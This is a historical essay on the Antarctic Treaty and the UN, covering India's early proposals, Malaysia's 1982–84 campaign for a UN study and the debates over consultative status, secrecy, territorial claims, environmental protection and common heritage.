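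| Subject | India's memorandum, July 1958 | Antarctic Treaty, December 1959 | Other known origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Use "solely for peaceful purposes" | Article I: "peaceful purposes only", with a ban on bases and weapons tests | British and American plans of early 1958 |
| Tensions | No use that would "create or accentuate world tensions" | Preamble: not "the scene or object of international discord" | New Zealand's draft of the preamble |
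| Claims | No state has to renounce its claims | Article IV: no renunciation, and no new or larger claims | Chilean plan of 1948; American policy since 1924 |
| Nuclear explosions | No mention | Article V: a ban on explosions and on dumping radioactive waste | Argentine proposal of October 1959 |
| Who decides | "The world community as a whole" | The twelve signatories, and later parties that do substantial research there | American plan for states with a "direct and substantial interest" |

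The dates count against borrowing from the 1958 memorandum, although the wording on peace, tensions and claims is close enough to suggest it. Eisenhower's invitation, issued more than two months earlier, already contained a freeze on the political status quo and a ban on war in Antarctica. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* describes these as the two "high principles" that the delegates expected to write into the treaty. By February 1958, Britain also had its own plan to internationalize and demilitarize the continent, as the *Press*' *Chile's View On Antarctic Plan* (1958) shows.

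India's 1956 proposals came early enough to have influenced the treaty, but so did several others. In 1948 Chile had suggested that governments set aside the territorial question while keeping their rights. *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, a lecture by a State Department official (Reynolds, 1963), traces Article IV to 1924, when the United States began refusing to recognize any claims while reserving its own rights. As an American account, the lecture may favor the American role, and Article IV protects claimants as well as states that reject claims. Still, the policy it describes predates India's first letter by more than thirty years.

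The language of peaceful use was also common at the time. Shortly before Menon withdrew the Antarctic item, the General Committee had debated how to title an item on "the peaceful use of outer space". New Zealand, which drafted the treaty's preamble, had its own tradition of thinking about Antarctica in international terms. Walter Nash, its prime minister in 1959, had proposed a form of UN trusteeship for the continent.

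Musto's detailed history of Article V, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica, traces it to Argentina rather than India. Indian influence on the treaty would most likely appear in this article, because India had been the first government to suggest such a ban. The preparatory meetings hardly touched the subject, partly because some diplomats feared a deadlock. On 19 October 1959 Argentina's chief delegate, Adolfo Scilingo, surprised the conference by proposing a ban on all nuclear explosions. The United States objected because it wanted to keep the option of using explosions for science and engineering. Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day under pressure from the nuclear powers and France.

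Argentina then joined Australia in a weaker proposal to allow non-military nuclear explosions after notice and consultation. On 10 November the Argentine Congress passed a resolution against any nuclear explosion in Antarctica, and the delegation returned to supporting a complete ban. The Soviet Union changed its position several times. The United States gave way on 24 November to save the treaty, and all twelve delegations agreed on Article V four days later.

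Argentine officials told the Americans that the public feared fallout and was still upset about American nuclear tests over the South Atlantic in August and September 1958. India had submitted its memorandum before those tests. Argentina had opposed India's proposal in 1956, but three years later, for its own reasons, it secured the ban that India had wanted. Its diplomats may have remembered the Indian proposal, but Musto's account of their motives does not depend on it.

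Similar wording could support a claim that India influenced the twelve if a draft, an instruction or a delegate's remark linked that wording to India. Otherwise, it shows only that India and the twelve wanted some of the same things.

### Whether the threat of a debate mattered

There is better evidence that India affected how the twelve negotiated the treaty. Musto writes that they negotiated outside the UN partly to keep non-aligned African and Asian states, and communist states other than the Soviet Union, out of decisions on Antarctica. Paul Daniels, the American diplomat who prepared the conference, also wanted to keep the People's Republic of China from joining the treaty.

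The published American documents for 1958–1960 give this account some support. The US State Department's index to them places India's position in a National Security Council report on Antarctica, which comes before the note of 24 March in the volume. American planners therefore knew of India's position before they approached the eleven governments. Of roughly 175 pages on Antarctica, the index lists five on India's interest or position and twelve on discussion of the continent at the UN. Page counts are a crude measure of importance, but these suggest that a debate in the Assembly worried the planners more than India did.

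The Chilean historian Mario Barros van Buren went further. He argued that alarm over India's initiative united the states with Antarctic interests and was one reason they accepted the American invitation so quickly. Chile's own behaviour gives reason to doubt this. In February 1958 the *Press* reported that Chileans would accept international control only over pack ice or areas where nobody had established sovereign rights. A few months later Chile agreed to attend a conference on the whole continent. The American offer to freeze the claims explains that change at least as well as fear of another Indian proposal.

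The timing also limits what India can have caused. The Americans had been discussing an international regime with their allies since October 1957, a year when India did not raise the subject in the Assembly. In January 1958 the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that policy needed "serious and urgent study". They feared that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in Antarctica, and that the end of the Geophysical Year on 31 December would open the way to claims from the Eastern bloc. India's July memorandum came almost four months after the first American note.

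The Americans did not choose the twelve solely to exclude India. Their index also records Brazilian and Italian interest in Antarctica and Polish activity there, but they invited none of those countries. Brazil had been part of the Latin American bloc that opposed India in 1956.

India probably did make some difference, though. Britain showed it the American note, Moscow asked for its opinion, and American planners considered its position. The most plausible account is that Soviet activity and the approaching end of the Geophysical Year made an agreement urgent, while the prospect of a UN debate gave the twelve another reason to reach it among themselves. If so, India's pressure worked against its central demand. By the end of 1959 Antarctica had most of the rules India wanted, but the Assembly had played no part in making them. India could have joined the treaty as a non-voting member, but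 it stayed outside until 1983.

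## How Malaysia put Antarctica on the UN agenda, 1982–1984

For a quarter-century after India's second attempt, no government formally asked the General Assembly to take up Antarctica. In the mid-1970s, however, some developing countries complained in the fisheries committee of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that the treaty parties were not managing Antarctic marine life in the interests of all humanity (United Nations, 2025). Malaysia turned such complaints into a campaign, and in November 1983 the Assembly held its first debate on the continent.

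### Mahathir's proposal

On 29 September 1982, Mahathir bin Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister since 1981, told the General Assembly that the UN, having just finished its long conference on the law of the sea, should turn next to Antarctica, the largest area of land with neither natives nor settlers. He argued that the continent belonged to the international community and not to its discoverers, just as colonies had not belonged to the colonial powers. According to Hayashi, he proposed that either the UN administer Antarctica or "the present occupants" act as trustees for the nations of the world.

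India had asked for much less in 1958, when it did not challenge any territorial claim. Mahathir's second suggestion, a trusteeship, would have kept the treaty parties in charge from day to day, but it was still incompatible with the claims.

The seabed convention, a recent victory for developing countries, explains much of his timing. On 9 December 1982, at the convention's signing session in Montego Bay, Jamaica, Malaysia's foreign minister called Antarctica "another area of common interest" and spoke of its immense potential for mankind. Malaysian diplomats also cited the Moon Agreement of 1979, which applies the common heritage principle to the moon. The agreement was a weaker precedent because few states had signed it. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate counted only eleven in 1983, and neither superpower was among them. But Chile had ratified it, even though it rejected the common heritage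 principle for Antarctica.

Malaysia also had a reason to hurry, because the consultative parties were negotiating rules for Antarctic mining in private. Once they agreed, outsiders would face another regime settled without them. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the 1983 debate, Malaysia's ambassador, Zainal Abidin, complained that the parties told everyone else that mining would not be profitable until the next century while they pursued a minerals agreement "seriously and secretly". He cited an estimate of 45 billion barrels of oil in the continental shelf of western Antarctica alone.

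Some treaty members did expect to profit. *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* (Christian Science Monitor, 4 October 1983) reported that they regarded states with a scientific investment in Antarctica as "pioneer investors" who should gain more than latecomers, whom one member called "the Malaysias of this world".

There is less evidence about domestic politics. Tepper and Haward (2005), in *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*, attribute that position to domestic concerns and to international and regional interests, and emphasize Mahathir's personal role from 1982 until his retirement. But the domestic programme they single out, the Vision 2020 development plan, dates from 1991, so it cannot explain why Malaysia first challenged the treaty parties, though it helps to explain why Malaysia later grew closer to them.

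Mahathir's worldview better explains how the campaign began. He was an outspoken critic of the remnants of colonial rule, and Zainal Abidin, the ambassador, described the Antarctic regime as its last vestige. Zainal Abidin also linked the campaign to the developing countries' demand for a new international economic order. Malaysia could lead those countries on Antarctica with very little risk, since it had no stations or claims there to lose.

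### From New Delhi to New York

Malaysia sought support from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about a hundred mostly developing countries outside the two Cold War blocs. Some of the movement's leaders resisted the Malaysian proposal at their New Delhi summit in March 1983, but the summit's economic declaration included two paragraphs on Antarctica. The leaders wanted the continent to stay peaceful and open to all nations, and its resources to benefit all mankind. They called on the UN to make a comprehensive study that would consider "all relevant factors, including the Antarctic Treaty". They did not propose UN administration or use the phrase "common heritage". Mahathir had first asked the UN to govern Antarctica. He now asked only for a study, and in return gained the support of the non-aligned countries.

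On 13 July Malaysia told the group in New York that it would seek an agenda item. The formal request followed on 11 August, co-sponsored by Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state that had joined the UN less than two years before. Jacobs and Omardin (1983) signed the *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* for the two governments. In a mild explanatory memorandum, they praised the scientific work done under the treaty and proposed examining whether a "truly universal framework" under the UN might serve mankind better. They also credited a Polynesian navigator with finding the continent around the year 650, which counted against territorial claims based on discovery. They asked for a debate in the full Assembly, but the Assembly sent the item to the First Committee.

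### How the consultative parties responded

The consultative parties had expected this. Australia coordinated their response, and its ambassador, Richard Woolcott, chaired their group in New York. Archive records show that the parties already had an informal Australian note, *Discussion of Antarctica in the United Nations*, with the New Delhi paragraphs attached, at the preparatory meeting for their 1983 session in Canberra. When the session opened in September, the delegates had another Australian note, *Discussion of Antarctica in the United Nations* (1983), which Australia revised within a day.

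On 19 August, eight days after Malaysia's request, the parties adopted a common position and conveyed it to the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar. The United States and the Soviet Union, then on very bad terms, jointly sent representatives to recommend to him, in effect, that the UN leave the treaty alone. On 12 September the parties gave Brazil and India a vote. The General Committee took up Malaysia's request nine days later.

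Countries including Singapore, the Philippines, Thailand, Pakistan, Algeria, Sierra Leone and Guyana spoke for the item there. The consultative parties spoke against it and then declined to take part in the decision. The full Assembly placed the item on its agenda on 23 September. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Fiftieth Meeting* (1984), Woolcott explained that his group thought any problems were best solved within the treaty system but, in a spirit of compromise, "did not stand in the way".

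The British government went further when Ray Whitney, a junior foreign minister, told Parliament on 28 November that Britain had "not opposed discussion of Antarctica at the United Nations" (Hansard, 1983). That is true of the decision itself, but it leaves out the consultative parties' arguments against a debate. Non-participation let them object without losing a vote or having a published count show how few states agreed with them.

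Woolcott set out their objections in a joint letter of 5 October, which the United Nations circulated to all members. He said Malaysia and Antigua were suggesting "revision or replacement" of the treaty, and warned that this would undermine peace and law in Antarctica. He thought it unrealistic, given the state of the world, to expect governments to agree on anything better, and pointed out that only the treaty's parties could legally change the treaty. The parties had no plans to do so. Hansard (1983) records Whitney saying on 31 October that they had not discussed changing it.

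Malaysia had not asked in its request for the treaty to be revised or replaced, so Woolcott was answering Mahathir's speech of the year before more than the memorandum, with some justification.

### What Malaysia wanted

On 4 October The Christian Science Monitor reported that Malaysia and most other developing countries did not claim that Antarctica was the common heritage of mankind. It quoted a European diplomat who called the Malaysian request "a cautious first step". But within a fortnight Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Musa Hitam, told the Assembly that his government considered Antarctica the common heritage of mankind and that it was time to prepare to apply the principle there, though he asked only for a study.

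British diplomats noticed the mismatch. In *Antarctica*, a confidential letter of 14 October from the British mission in New York to a Foreign Office lawyer, Berman (1983) called the speech unhelpful and reported growing doubts about Malaysia's real intentions. He wrote that the speech contained "more than one contradiction which we shall be able to exploit". New Zealand's diplomats had asked him whether the claimants should reply at once to protect their rights. He advised against it, and they agreed. He thought Musa had "back-pedalled almost entirely" on sovereignty compared with Zainal Abidin's statement in the General Committee, and that the claimants could correct the record later in the First Committee.

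Berman's reading was generous. Musa had not directly attacked the territorial claims, but he had described Antarctica as outside national jurisdiction, which was incompatible with them.

When Zainal Abidin opened Malaysia's case on 28 November, he again combined a small request with a large ambition. "At this stage our objective is truly a modest one", he told the First Committee, and he insisted that a study would prejudge nothing. Yet he also recommended the common heritage principle and ended by calling for a representative regime "beyond the Antarctic Treaty" within the framework of the UN. The words "at this stage" probably describe Malaysian policy best. The newspaper had described the request accurately but mistaken it for the policy. Malaysia greatly reduced what it asked the Assembly to do between 1982 and 1983, but there is little sign that it had changed its mind about who should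 govern Antarctica.

### Resolution 38/77

The First Committee debated Antarctica at five meetings over three days, for a total of nine hours according to Beck (1984) in *The United Nations and Antarctica*. The outcome was never much in doubt, because the two sides had been negotiating a text in private. Eight countries sponsored the United Nations' *Draft resolution* (1983) on the day the debate opened, and Indonesia, Oman, Turkey and Uganda had joined by the time the committee acted on it. Woolcott describes the draft in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Forty-Sixth Meeting* (1984) as the product of "a long and very delicate series of negotiations" between its sponsors and the treaty members.

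The sponsors got their study, an invitation to every UN member to submit its views, and a place on the next year's agenda. The treaty members had a say in the terms of the study, which was to be "comprehensive, factual and objective" and to take "fully into account the Antarctic Treaty system and other relevant factors". In New Delhi the treaty had been one relevant factor among several, but the new wording put it first and left the other factors unnamed.

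The bargain almost failed on the last day, when the African states proposed an amendment directed at South Africa's membership of the treaty. The chairman, Malaysia and Australia appealed to them to withdraw it, and they did, on the understanding that the Secretary-General would take their views into account. The committee then adopted the draft without a vote.

Chile said afterwards that it had not objected because it understood that the study would be strictly factual and that any later discussion would respect the existing legal system. The other delegations had not agreed to those conditions. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 38/77 on 15 December 1983, also without a vote, according to the United Nations voting record.

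### Why Malaysia got a debate and India did not

The UN had doubled from 79 members in November 1956, when Malaysia was still under British rule, to 158 by the autumn of 1983. The treaty then had 28 parties, based on figures Woolcott gave a year later. South Africa was one of them, but the Assembly had barred its delegation since 1974, so the parties could cast at most 27 votes. India's opponents in 1956 had also started with 27 votes, which was a third of the Assembly then but about a sixth in 1983. The parties would have needed some fifty more votes to be sure of keeping the item off the agenda.

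Opponents would also have had trouble finding support, because many of the governments that might have helped them in 1956 now backed Malaysia. The Philippines, Thailand and Turkey, all American allies, sponsored its resolution. The Latin American states had unanimously opposed India, but Antigua and Barbuda and Guyana had since joined the UN, and both supported the item. Bolivia, one of the original twenty Latin American members, welcomed the study as a first step towards a "humanist approach" to the continent. India had made both its requests alone, whereas Malaysia had a co-sponsor, the support of its South-East Asian neighbours and a summit declaration.

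Soviet and American diplomats were lobbying together against Malaysia, so nobody could accuse it of serving Moscow, as some had accused India. The treaty's defenders liked to cite cooperation between the two superpowers as an achievement, but here it made the dispute look like one between a few powerful states and everyone else.

Numbers and allies got Malaysia's item onto the agenda. The modesty of the request cannot be the main reason it fared differently from India's in 1958, since India's was modest too. But modesty helps to explain why the consultative parties then negotiated a resolution instead of voting against one. A factual study was hard to oppose in public, and Antigua's delegate warned them that trying to stop it would suggest "a sinister motive".

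The treaty probably made the claimants less afraid of a debate. In 1956 they had only their disputed claims to defend, but by 1983 the treaty protected those claims whatever delegates said in New York, and the claimants could also point to more than twenty years of peace and shared science. Chile, which had led the lobbying against India, now conceded that a discussion might usefully spread knowledge of the treaty system.

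### The study and the committee

After the resolution passed, Malaysia proposed that the Assembly set up a special committee on Antarctica to examine the Secretary-General's study and recommend what to do next. As in 1983, Malaysia first sought support from the non-aligned countries. This time they did not endorse the idea, and Hayashi attributes the refusal mainly to India and Argentina.

The Non-Aligned Movement made decisions by consensus, so a few determined members could stop a proposal. India, which now chaired the movement, had told the UN in 1958 that only the world community as a whole could act on Antarctica. But it had since gained a vote under the treaty, and the proposed committee would have reviewed a group to which it belonged. Argentina had belonged to that group from the start and also claimed territory in Antarctica. Its foreign minister had already told the Assembly that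 any UN initiative must lead to the consolidation of the treaty. Neither government had prevented the study, but a standing committee with a mandate to recommend changes was a more serious matter. When the non-aligned ministers met during the Assembly's 1984 session, they only welcomed resolution 38/77 and hoped for wider cooperation.

The UN issued the study late, in mid-November 1984, less than two weeks before the First Committee was to debate it. The first part covered Antarctica's geography, law, politics, economics and science, and the second, in three volumes, reproduced the views of 54 states. About two-thirds of the UN's 159 members had not contributed, which suggests that many governments were willing to support a debate on Antarctica but had little to say about it.

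Every delegation that spoke on the study praised it, but Malaysia also listed omissions. Zain Azraai, Zainal Abidin's successor, wanted to know how much influence the non-voting parties really had and what happened in the heads-of-delegation sessions that excluded them. He said the study's objectivity was perhaps difficult to judge objectively, and he found its passages on the treaty system's relations with UN agencies "carefully crafted to the point of disingenuousness".

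Zain announced in the same speech, on 28 November, that Malaysia would not press for its committee that year. He had imagined a small group of treaty parties and outsiders from all regions that would work through specific issues quietly and often in private. Opponents had told him the treaty worked well, a committee would weaken it, the UN had more urgent business and governments should read the study first. He suspected some of them simply believed "the United Nations has no business to be dealing with Antarctica at all".

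He said a committee was nothing to fear, citing the UN's committee on the Indian Ocean, which after many years had still not held the conference it was authorized to organize. But that example also gave reason to doubt that a committee on Antarctica would achieve much.

Hayashi found that by then the critics acknowledged the treaty's achievements more readily than in 1983 and tended to ask for changes to it rather than a rival regime. Antigua and Barbuda now proposed keeping the treaty and creating an authority under it, where representatives of every region would sit beside the consultative parties.

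The consultative parties had also made small concessions. They had invited the non-voting parties to observe their Canberra meeting in 1983, and in 1984 they agreed to admit them to the minerals talks. They gave up little by admitting observers, but Woolcott presented these changes as proof of the system's openness. Zain thought the UN debates had prompted them, and even the Heritage Foundation's *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling* acknowledges that the parties made their system more accessible largely in response to criticism.

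Malaysia had chosen to proceed by consensus "if at all possible", and consensus gave the treaty parties a veto over the next step. After intensive negotiations, the two sides agreed that governments had not had enough time to consider the study. The Assembly adopted resolution 39/152 without a vote, thanking the Secretary-General and putting Antarctica on the agenda for 1985.

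## The arguments over who should decide for Antarctica

The First Committee held ten meetings on Antarctica in 1983 and 1984. While diplomats negotiated privately over a study and a committee, delegates at these public meetings debated whether a state's work on the continent entitled it to make the rules there. Malaysia and its supporters thought it did not, or at least not on every subject. The consultative parties replied that they had taken on burdens other states had not.

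Hayashi sorted these speeches by issue in 1986, when he was legal counsellor at Japan's mission to the UN. Japan is one of the original consultative parties, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He sets out both sides with references, and the verbatim records generally support his quotations. He is less neutral in his judgement that many of the early criticisms rested on misunderstanding or lack of information. That was true of some criticisms, but not of the main one.

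### Accession without a vote

Malaysia's ambassador, Zainal Abidin, knew that any UN member could join the treaty, but he objected to the terms. According to the UN General Assembly's record of 28 November 1983, he described a "two-tier membership structure, characterized by gross inequality", in which a new party had to accept all the rules without any say in them. He said most states would find "accession without representation" extremely difficult to accept and could not afford the research needed to gain a vote.

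Two days later Wasiuddin, the delegate of Bangladesh, compared consultative status to membership of the social clubs of British India. Indians could apply, but the members could "black-ball" them, or vote to keep them out. According to the United Nations record, he had the research test in mind. Bangladesh had been under colonial rule when others explored Antarctica, and he expected it to need many more years to acquire the money and expertise. He suggested that a regional group might share a membership, or that a developing country might attach itself to a treaty party.

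Making it easier to join would not have satisfied everyone. According to the United Nations record, Sri Lanka's Dhanapala told the committee in 1984 that his country was "not only complaining about the price of the admission ticket" but also asking why there was a ticket at all and who had the authority to issue it.

Some treaty members shared the complaint. China had joined only months before the 1983 debate and did not yet have a vote. Its delegate, Qian Jiadong, said that the treaty placed undue restrictions on developing countries and that parties as well as outsiders objected to this. Peru, another party without a vote, asked for a larger role in the minerals talks. Both governments had read and signed the treaty, so misunderstanding does not explain their objections.

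New Zealand's Harland gave the consultative parties' main reply. He said that a government starting a scientific programme in Antarctica immediately takes on practical, financial and legal responsibilities, which it can meet only by consulting the others working there. It therefore made sense, he argued, for those countries to play a larger part in running the system. Zegers, of Chile, told the UN General Assembly's committee that the two categories reflected "only degrees of participation, with equal opportunities for all". He argued that the continent was harsh and its ecosystem fragile, and that a state could not acquire the necessary knowledge quickly. In 1984 he spoke of an "Antarctic career" open to any country, and offered places on Chile's expeditions to scientists from developing countries that had joined the treaty.

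Harland's argument gives a good reason for active states to have a say, but it doesn't show that other states should have none. States that run neighbouring stations need to agree among themselves on radio links or waste disposal, but at the same meetings they also decided what the continent should be used for. Zegers's equal opportunity was little use to a government that could not afford to take it up. The test excluded countries that were small or very poor, and those that had other uses for the money. It did not exclude all developing countries, since Argentina, Brazil, Chile and India all had votes by 1984.

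The consultative parties also defended their system as representative. Woolcott pointed out that the treaty's 32 members included six of the seven most populous nations, and Zegers said the members represented the majority of mankind. They did so only if China was counted, and China still had no vote.

Australia and India added that unequal tiers were not unusual and existed in the UN itself. Five permanent members of the Security Council, for example, have a veto. This was a fair answer to UN members who called the treaty undemocratic. But the General Assembly elects the Council's other members, so states without a seat still help to choose who sits there. Non-consultative parties did not elect anyone to the consultative meetings, and the 127 UN members outside the treaty had never accepted its tiers.

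Zain made Malaysia's most careful argument in 1984. According to the United Nations record, he was willing to hear the case that the consultative parties' special expertise justified leaving scientific research, the environment and even security to them. But he still asked who had given them that right and why they should not answer to the international community. He did not think their expertise in mining and sharing its proceeds was self-evident. The research test belonged to a treaty that had grown out of a scientific programme, and he asked how the parties could justify using it again for minerals.

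Zain also rejected the idea that the parties were acting as trustees for mankind, arguing that trustees could not appoint themselves and should have no material interest in the property. None of the replies in these debates fully answers his objections. Skill in glaciology qualifies a government to judge a research plan, but not to decide how the world should divide the income from an oilfield.

### Rules that bind only those who make them

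Britain made a more ambitious defence in a 1984 statement, quoted by Hayashi, that the consultative parties' decisions "virtually always" curtailed their own freedom to act in some way. If so, nobody outside the group lost anything, and the arrangement accorded with "natural justice".

John Heap, who spoke for Britain, developed the point a year later in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 53rd Meeting* (1985). He said he could think of no agreement under the treaty with any purpose except avoiding disagreement. All of them limited what the consultative parties themselves could do, such as damaging historic monuments, disturbing research or killing penguins. A state that gained consultative status took on obligations, including the cost of research, and the only substantive right it gained was to inspect other countries' stations. The treaty also did not keep anyone out of Antarctica.

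The argument works well for rules that protect penguins. If Britain forbids its scientists to disturb a colony, Malaysia loses nothing. But even these rules could affect outsiders. Heap said that if a non-party sent an expedition, the treaty would oblige the consultative parties to take steps, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that the expedition did nothing contrary to the treaty's purposes. Those purposes, he said, included protecting wildlife and the environment. A Malaysian expedition would have been free to land, but it would have come under pressure to respect standards that Malaysia had not helped to set.

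Fishing is a harder case. The main catch was krill, the small shrimp-like crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. Zainal Abidin said the annual catch had grown from about 145,000 tonnes in 1978 to more than 500,000, and that nobody knew whether this was slowing the recovery of endangered whales. A catch limit restrains the fleets already there, as Heap's argument requires, but it also determines how much krill is left for the whales and for any fleet that arrives later. If the limit is too high, other countries share the loss but have no vote to lower it. The 1980 convention on Antarctic marine life was open to all states, but Zegers acknowledged that a higher level of participation in it also depended on activity.

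Britain could fairly reply that without the convention the same fleets would have fished with no limit. Outsiders were better off with these rules than with none, though they might have done even better if they had helped write them.

The defence fails for mining. In 1977 the consultative parties agreed to hold off exploration and exploitation until they had a minerals regime, and that moratorium restricted only themselves. But the regime they were negotiating would set the terms on which somebody could drill. Oil that one company extracts is no longer there for anyone else, and a spill could damage fisheries and wildlife in which other countries have an interest. Zain quoted an article by Evan Luard, a former minister in the British Foreign Office, who asked who could decide when, where, how and by whom the resources were exploited, and who should receive the royalties. Deciding those questions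 means distributing wealth. The word "virtually" in the British statement allowed for this exception, and mining was the subject that had brought many critics into the debate.

Harland replied that minerals might never be found in commercial quantities, that the aim was to prevent a scramble, and that other states could join the regime. In 1981 the parties had also promised not to prejudice "the interests of all mankind" in Antarctica. The promise was worth having, but it implies that the rules could affect people whose governments had no vote on them.

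Britain also objected to wider voting because the consultative parties decided by consensus, so each additional member could block decisions. The British argued that it would "fly in the face of reason" to give that power to countries that did nothing in Antarctica and could not carry out the resulting obligations. This is a good reason not to extend consensus to more than 150 governments. It is a weaker argument against majority voting, but under majority voting a claimant could lose a decision about land it considered its own.

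### Secret meetings and published results

Jacobs, the delegate of Antigua and Barbuda, made the most sweeping complaint about secrecy. According to the UN General Assembly's record, he said that the consultative parties had met in secret at all twelve of their regular meetings and at their special sessions on marine life and minerals, and that "even their own people" knew nothing of the decisions. He argued that the world had a right to know what they decided and why. Singapore described the consultative parties' work as "cloaked with secrecy". Zainal Abidin said that information about Antarctica circulated among the consultative parties and did not reach even the treaty's ordinary members.

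On the same day, Ray Whitney answered a question about this practice in the British Parliament. According to Hansard, he said the details of the proceedings were not public, as was usual in talks between governments, but that Britain published the final reports and recommendations as official papers. Zegers told the committee that the parties also published a handbook of their measures, and that the UN library had a copy.

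Jacobs was therefore wrong about the decisions, as his own speech shows. He knew that the parties had adopted some 130 recommendations, on subjects from the environmental effects of mining to a commemorative postage stamp. He was right that the reasons for them were hard to discover, because a reader of the final report would learn what the governments had agreed, but might not learn which of them had resisted it or what the meeting had rejected.

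Harland defended the closed sessions, arguing that diplomats need privacy to reconcile their differences. He admitted that the parties had perhaps done too little to explain their work, and said they were looking for ways to open their meetings. In 1985, Heap was less apologetic. He told the United Nations committee that the Secretary-General already had about twenty feet of shelving filled with British scientific papers, and that anyone who wanted information only had to ask. He said that only the minerals negotiations were restricted. This appears to conflict with Whitney's answer two years earlier, unless practice had changed.

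Diplomats normally negotiate in confidence and publish the results, and the UN did the same. Malaysia and the consultative parties had themselves negotiated the 1983 resolution in private. But this defence of confidentiality is weaker when the people excluded from the talks have no delegate in them. Unlike a citizen of New Zealand, who could ask a minister what New Zealand had argued for, a citizen of Zambia had nobody to ask and could do nothing about the result after publication. Zain recognised this problem in 1984 when he asked whether non-voting parties and UN agencies received the relevant papers before the consultative parties made their decisions. The complaint was also strongest for the minerals talks, where Heap admitted the restriction, because a minerals agreement could affect outsiders more than anything the parties had decided before.

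### Colonial claims and Article IV

Several developing countries argued that the territorial claims should have ended with the empires that produced them. Pakistan called the claims "a vestige of the colonial era", and Ghana rejected discovery and proximity as grounds for owning land. Dhanapala said the scramble for Antarctica had been no different from the scramble for other continents. Sri Lanka and many other countries were colonies at the time and had neither the independence nor the resources to send their own explorers.

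The comparison with other continents is only partly right. Nobody lived in Antarctica, so the claimants conquered no one, and four of them, Argentina, Australia, Chile and New Zealand, had been colonies themselves. Dhanapala's argument about opportunity was stronger. States had acquired their claims when much of the world could not compete for them, and it was hard to see why a country that became independent in 1948 should accept the outcome as fair.

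Other critics worried that the treaty had only postponed the dispute. Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Oman, according to Hayashi, saw no guarantee that it would not return, perhaps when a claimant left the treaty. Pakistan and Malaysia asked whether claimants could declare exclusive economic zones off the Antarctic coast, which under the law of the sea would give them control of fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles out. The consultative parties disagreed. Some thought declaring a zone would enlarge a claim, which Article IV forbids, but the claimants generally reserved the right to declare such zones.

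The claimants maintained that their titles were valid, but in the debates the consultative parties relied mainly on Article IV, which leaves every position on sovereignty unchanged. Heap explained why in 1985 by comparing the article to the lid of Pandora's box. Inside were three countries that claimed much of the same territory, two that believed they could make claims of their own, and nine that thought sovereignty was irrelevant and that they had every right to go anywhere. He described the consultative parties as sitting on the lid, "somewhat precariously and uncomfortably", while the critics pushed at it.

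He also argued that the twelve signatories had banned military activity out of fear of conflict rather than for its own sake. They could not agree on whether territory or nationality should determine who regulated what, and they feared that someone would try to settle the matter by force. So they set the dispute aside and ruled out using force to influence it. The critics could not expect to keep the ban, he argued, if they undid the bargain that had made it possible.

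That is a serious argument, and Malaysia had no detailed plan for what would happen to the claims if the treaty collapsed. The argument supports leaving the claims alone, but it does not show that they are justified. It also leaves out the strain that the consultative parties were themselves putting on this arrangement by negotiating over minerals. Somebody must have the authority to grant a mining licence. Article IV had let the parties avoid saying who that was for more than twenty years, but now they had to find an answer.

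Heap also challenged the critics' use of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they often cited for its treatment of the deep seabed as common heritage. He told the committee that the same convention had brought "the greatest single extension of State rights that mankind has ever seen", because it gave coastal countries so much of the ocean. States that had fought for those rights could hardly treat other states' national claims as shameful. The inconsistency was real, although most coastal states were extending their rights from land that nobody disputed.

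### Who protects the environment

Malaysia doubted that the consultative parties could protect the continent from their own activities. Zainal Abidin told the committee that the system had no central body to review environmental effects and left enforcement to individual states, while its scientific committee could only advise. He accused private companies from several member countries of exploring for minerals despite the moratorium. Nigeria dismissed the existing rules as "voluntary codes of conduct". Hayashi reports that Ghana wanted a professional Antarctic environmental protection agency under the UN. A 1982 world congress on parks in Bali had called for the whole continent to become a world park.

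The consultative parties defended themselves by pointing to their environmental record. Harland counted nearly 70 recommendations on the environment, about half of all the recommendations they had adopted. These included measures in 1964 to protect native animals and birds. Separate conventions covered seals and marine life. The marine life convention was unusual because it treated the Southern Ocean's living resources as a single ecosystem, so a limit on krill had to take account of the whales that ate it. Sweden, which had joined the treaty but had no vote, considered this a sound basis for protecting the continent.

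Nigeria was wrong to call all of this voluntary, since the conventions bind their parties. But the 70 recommendations show how often governments discussed the environment and are little evidence of whether anyone obeyed. Not every government had approved every recommendation, and a state that broke one would ordinarily answer to its own authorities. Zainal Abidin was therefore right to criticize enforcement, but he did not show that a UN agency would have done better. It would have needed ships, aircraft and inspectors in one of the most expensive places on earth to work, and would have had to get them from the countries it was supposed to supervise.

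### The case for common heritage

Malaysia proposed treating Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind. Zainal Abidin credited Arvid Pardo, the Maltese ambassador, with pioneering the idea, and listed five elements of it. Zambia later gave much the same list. Comparing these elements with the treaty shows how far apart the two sides were.

| Element | Under the treaty in 1984 | What the critics wanted |
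|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | Article I already required it | To keep it |
| Non-appropriation | No new claims, but the seven old ones survived | No national ownership of any part |
| Preservation for future generations | Recommendations and two conventions, with enforcement by each state | Central supervision |
| International management | Decisions by the consultative parties | Decisions by a body representing all states or regions |
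| Sharing of benefits | Free exchange of scientific results, but no rule on income | A share of the income from resources |

Pakistan and Bangladesh argued that the continent suited the principle because it had no native population, a fragile ecology and possibly valuable minerals. Zambia's Kunda argued from decolonization. According to the United Nations record, he said that no state had ever appropriated Antarctica's resources and that the world had rejected the colonial premise on which states had once appropriated such resources, so it was "only logical" to govern them in common. He and others cited the treaties on outer space, the moon and the deep seabed as precedents.

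Most supporters of the common heritage principle wanted states to adopt it for Antarctica in future, but Ghana, the Philippines, Thailand and Tunisia held that it already applied. In July 1985 African leaders endorsed that view in the Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on the Question of Antarctica*, which called on member states to seek recognition of it at the UN. Such a declaration showed how much support the idea had, but it could not bind states that rejected the idea.

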